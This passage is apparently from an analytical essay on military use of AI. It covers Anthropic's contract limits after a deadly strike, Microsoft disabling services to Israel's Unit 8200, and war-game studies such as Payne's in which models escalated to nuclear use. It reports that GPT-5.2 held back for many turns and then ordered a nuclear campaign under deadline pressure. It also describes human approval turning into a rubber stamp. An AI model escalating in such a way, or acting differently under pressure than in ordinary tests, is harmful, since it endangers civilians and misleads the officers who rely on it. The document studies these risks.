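The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that these statements are hard to reconcile, because someone who doesn't know how the military used a model can't know whether that use followed the principle. Amodei may have been relying on general knowledge of how the military approves strikes. That would make his belief reasonable, but Anthropic would still be trusting the military's procedures without checking them. For the same reason, little follows from the company's February statement, reported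 in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO says he's sticking to AI "red lines"*, that it had no evidence of the military running into either of its two limits.

If Amodei is right and a person approved the strike, it did not violate Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons, even though more than a hundred children died. The limit requires human involvement but doesn't specify how much the person must know or how long they must spend on the decision. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warns that faster targeting could turn human approval into a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, raised a similar concern at a Stanford workshop: "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?"

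A contract limit that might have saved the school would have to regulate procedure. It could require someone to compare the building with a recent photograph before the military used a model's output in a target proposal, and require a record that an inspector general could read. The Pentagon has rejected two simpler terms, so it would almost certainly reject this one from a supplier, but Congress or the military itself could impose the same rule. Usage limits in contracts are better suited to banning a whole kind of use than to ensuring that the military takes care in a permitted one.

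### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Journalists helped Microsoft discover in 2025 how a customer was using its technology. That August the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, kept recordings of a vast number of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Much of the material was in a data centre in the Netherlands. Microsoft had already reviewed the Israeli military's use of its technology, and had said in May that it found no evidence that anyone had used it to harm people in Gaza.

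After the Guardian's August report, Microsoft brought in outside lawyers for a new review. Microsoft examined its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, but did not read the files of its customer, Israel's defence ministry, citing its privacy commitments. The records supported parts of the report, including the amount of storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Microsoft kept its other business with Israel, including cybersecurity.

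By then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings. Sources told the Guardian that the data left the Netherlands within days of the August story and that the unit planned to put it on Amazon Web Services. If so, a few days' notice was enough for the unit to save its archive, and Microsoft's decision ended the company's own part in the surveillance but did not stop it, as replaceability (A2) would predict.

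Microsoft showed that a large supplier can enforce a rule against a military customer. But the customer was a foreign ministry with no power to exclude Microsoft from American defence work. Unlike a developer on a classified network, Microsoft also ran the cloud itself, so it could see from its accounts how much storage the ministry used and where. With both Microsoft and Anthropic, the public learned of the use from people who talked to reporters, so leaks have so far been a more reliable way to monitor use than any the suppliers had.

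### Models in charge of a nuclear crisis

Researchers can observe models more closely in war games. The best-known early experiment is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. They had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight invented countries over two simulated weeks. The models tended to escalate, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some built up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. All five models are now obsolete, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

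Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The chosen action could differ from the announced one, and each side chose without seeing the other's choice for that turn.

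Nearly every game included nuclear threats from both sides. The table gives the share of games in which each model went further.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In the last column, 7% is one game and 14% is two, because each model played 12 games against its rivals and one against itself, which counts twice because it played both sides. Both of GPT-5.2's games reached the top of the scale because Payne's simulation sometimes replaced a move with a more violent one to imitate accidents. GPT-5.2 didn't choose all-out war in either game. Gemini did choose it in one game, by the fourth turn.

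GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then ordered a large nuclear campaign just before time ran out, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Payne warns that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Still, a model that seems cautious in ordinary tests may not be cautious in an emergency, when a general is most likely to want quick advice.

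Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. When the models calmed a crisis, they did so by using less force.

In August 2026, a larger study by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used single questions instead of games. It gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. The researchers varied which country the model advised and how alarming the description was, creating 9,514 prompts, and gave each model every prompt five times. The study came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon.

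In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rates of both no escalation (58%) and nuclear strikes (1.9%). Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

The same model also gave different answers to the same question. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on a third of the prompts no more than three of the five agreed. Some of this variation arose because Jensen and colleagues let the models answer with some randomness and shuffled the order of the options each time. But a staff officer who asks a model once sees only one answer, with no sign that a second try might have produced another.

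### Comparisons with people, and the limits of a game

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios, so their results can't show whether a model is more dangerous than a human adviser. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared teams of national security experts with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, which had no nuclear options. The models agreed with the experts on much of the general approach, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. These models are also old, and I know of no similar comparison for the ones the Pentagon uses now.

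Some other differences between a game and a war make it hard to draw conclusions from the results:

- The models acted as national leaders or advised them on the final choice. The Pentagon mostly uses models to sort information and propose options, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- The designers' choices affect how violent a game becomes. Payne's games had winners and losers, and one side had a leader who was willing to take risks. His models used nuclear weapons in most games, whereas those in the other study chose a nuclear strike in fewer than 2% of answers.
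- No city burns in a simulation. People also take risks in games that they might not take in office, and a model may treat an obvious exercise as a piece of fiction.
- The military may use specially trained versions, such as the "Mission Models" in OpenAI's contract papers, which could be more or less aggressive than the public ones.

Of these findings, the inconsistency may carry over best to real work. A model that changes its recommendation when nothing has changed is a poor adviser, whether the subject is a nuclear strike or a list of bridges. The tests therefore support a narrow version of R2: nobody should let these models choose how far to escalate. They provide little evidence about whether a model can translate an intercepted message or plan a delivery of spare parts. Amodei's objection to unreliable autonomous weapons is similarly narrow, since he accepted at least 98% of the Pentagon's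 intended uses, according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

### Could AI spare civilians?

Defenders of military AI point out that people make terrible mistakes without it. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the military misidentified its target. If software can detect what tired analysts miss, a developer that withholds it may let innocent people die. Amodei adds that a stronger America deters wars, which would avoid civilian deaths on a larger scale, though it is very hard to estimate how many wars deterrence has prevented.

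In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, proposed AI tools that would warn of civilians moving into an area, recognise protected symbols, and detect that a place had changed since the military last assessed it. A tool that detected such changes might have saved the school in Minab, where the walls and painted playground were visible from space. But Lewis and Ilachinski had no results from the use of AI in combat.

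Palantir built something similar, but only after the strike. It added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. One unnamed person familiar with the matter said it has already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but the person gave no number, and outsiders don't know how many bad targets the feature missed or how many good ones it flagged by mistake.

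Little evidence on accuracy has been published, and some of it is unfavourable. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers correctly identified objects in images about 84% of the time and Maven's software about 60% of the time, with much worse results in snow. The software has probably improved since then. Most of the other claims made for Maven concern speed, which can increase civilian deaths even when accuracy improves. For example, if an army makes 100 strikes and 4% hit the wrong place, it makes four mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but the army makes 300 strikes, it makes six mistakes. The extra strikes may end some wars sooner, but US forces had hit 13,000 targets in Iran by 6 April and were still fighting.

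The military could test the claim fairly cheaply. It could give two groups of analysts the same list of 500 possible targets, hide 25 outdated entries among them, and let only one group use the AI system. If that group caught more of the outdated entries in the same time, the claim's defenders would have the evidence they now lack. The exercise should also measure how carefully the analysts check the system's output, since investigators say misplaced trust contributed to the strike on Minab.

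Better models won't necessarily solve that problem. Suppose a system misses 10% of outdated entries, and analysts who don't trust it catch 80% of what it misses, so only 2% get through. If a newer system misses just 3% but is so good that the analysts stop checking, all 3% get through. A developer that expects rapid progress towards AGI can reasonably promise the Pentagon that its models will make fewer errors, but not that officers will keep looking for the ones that remain.
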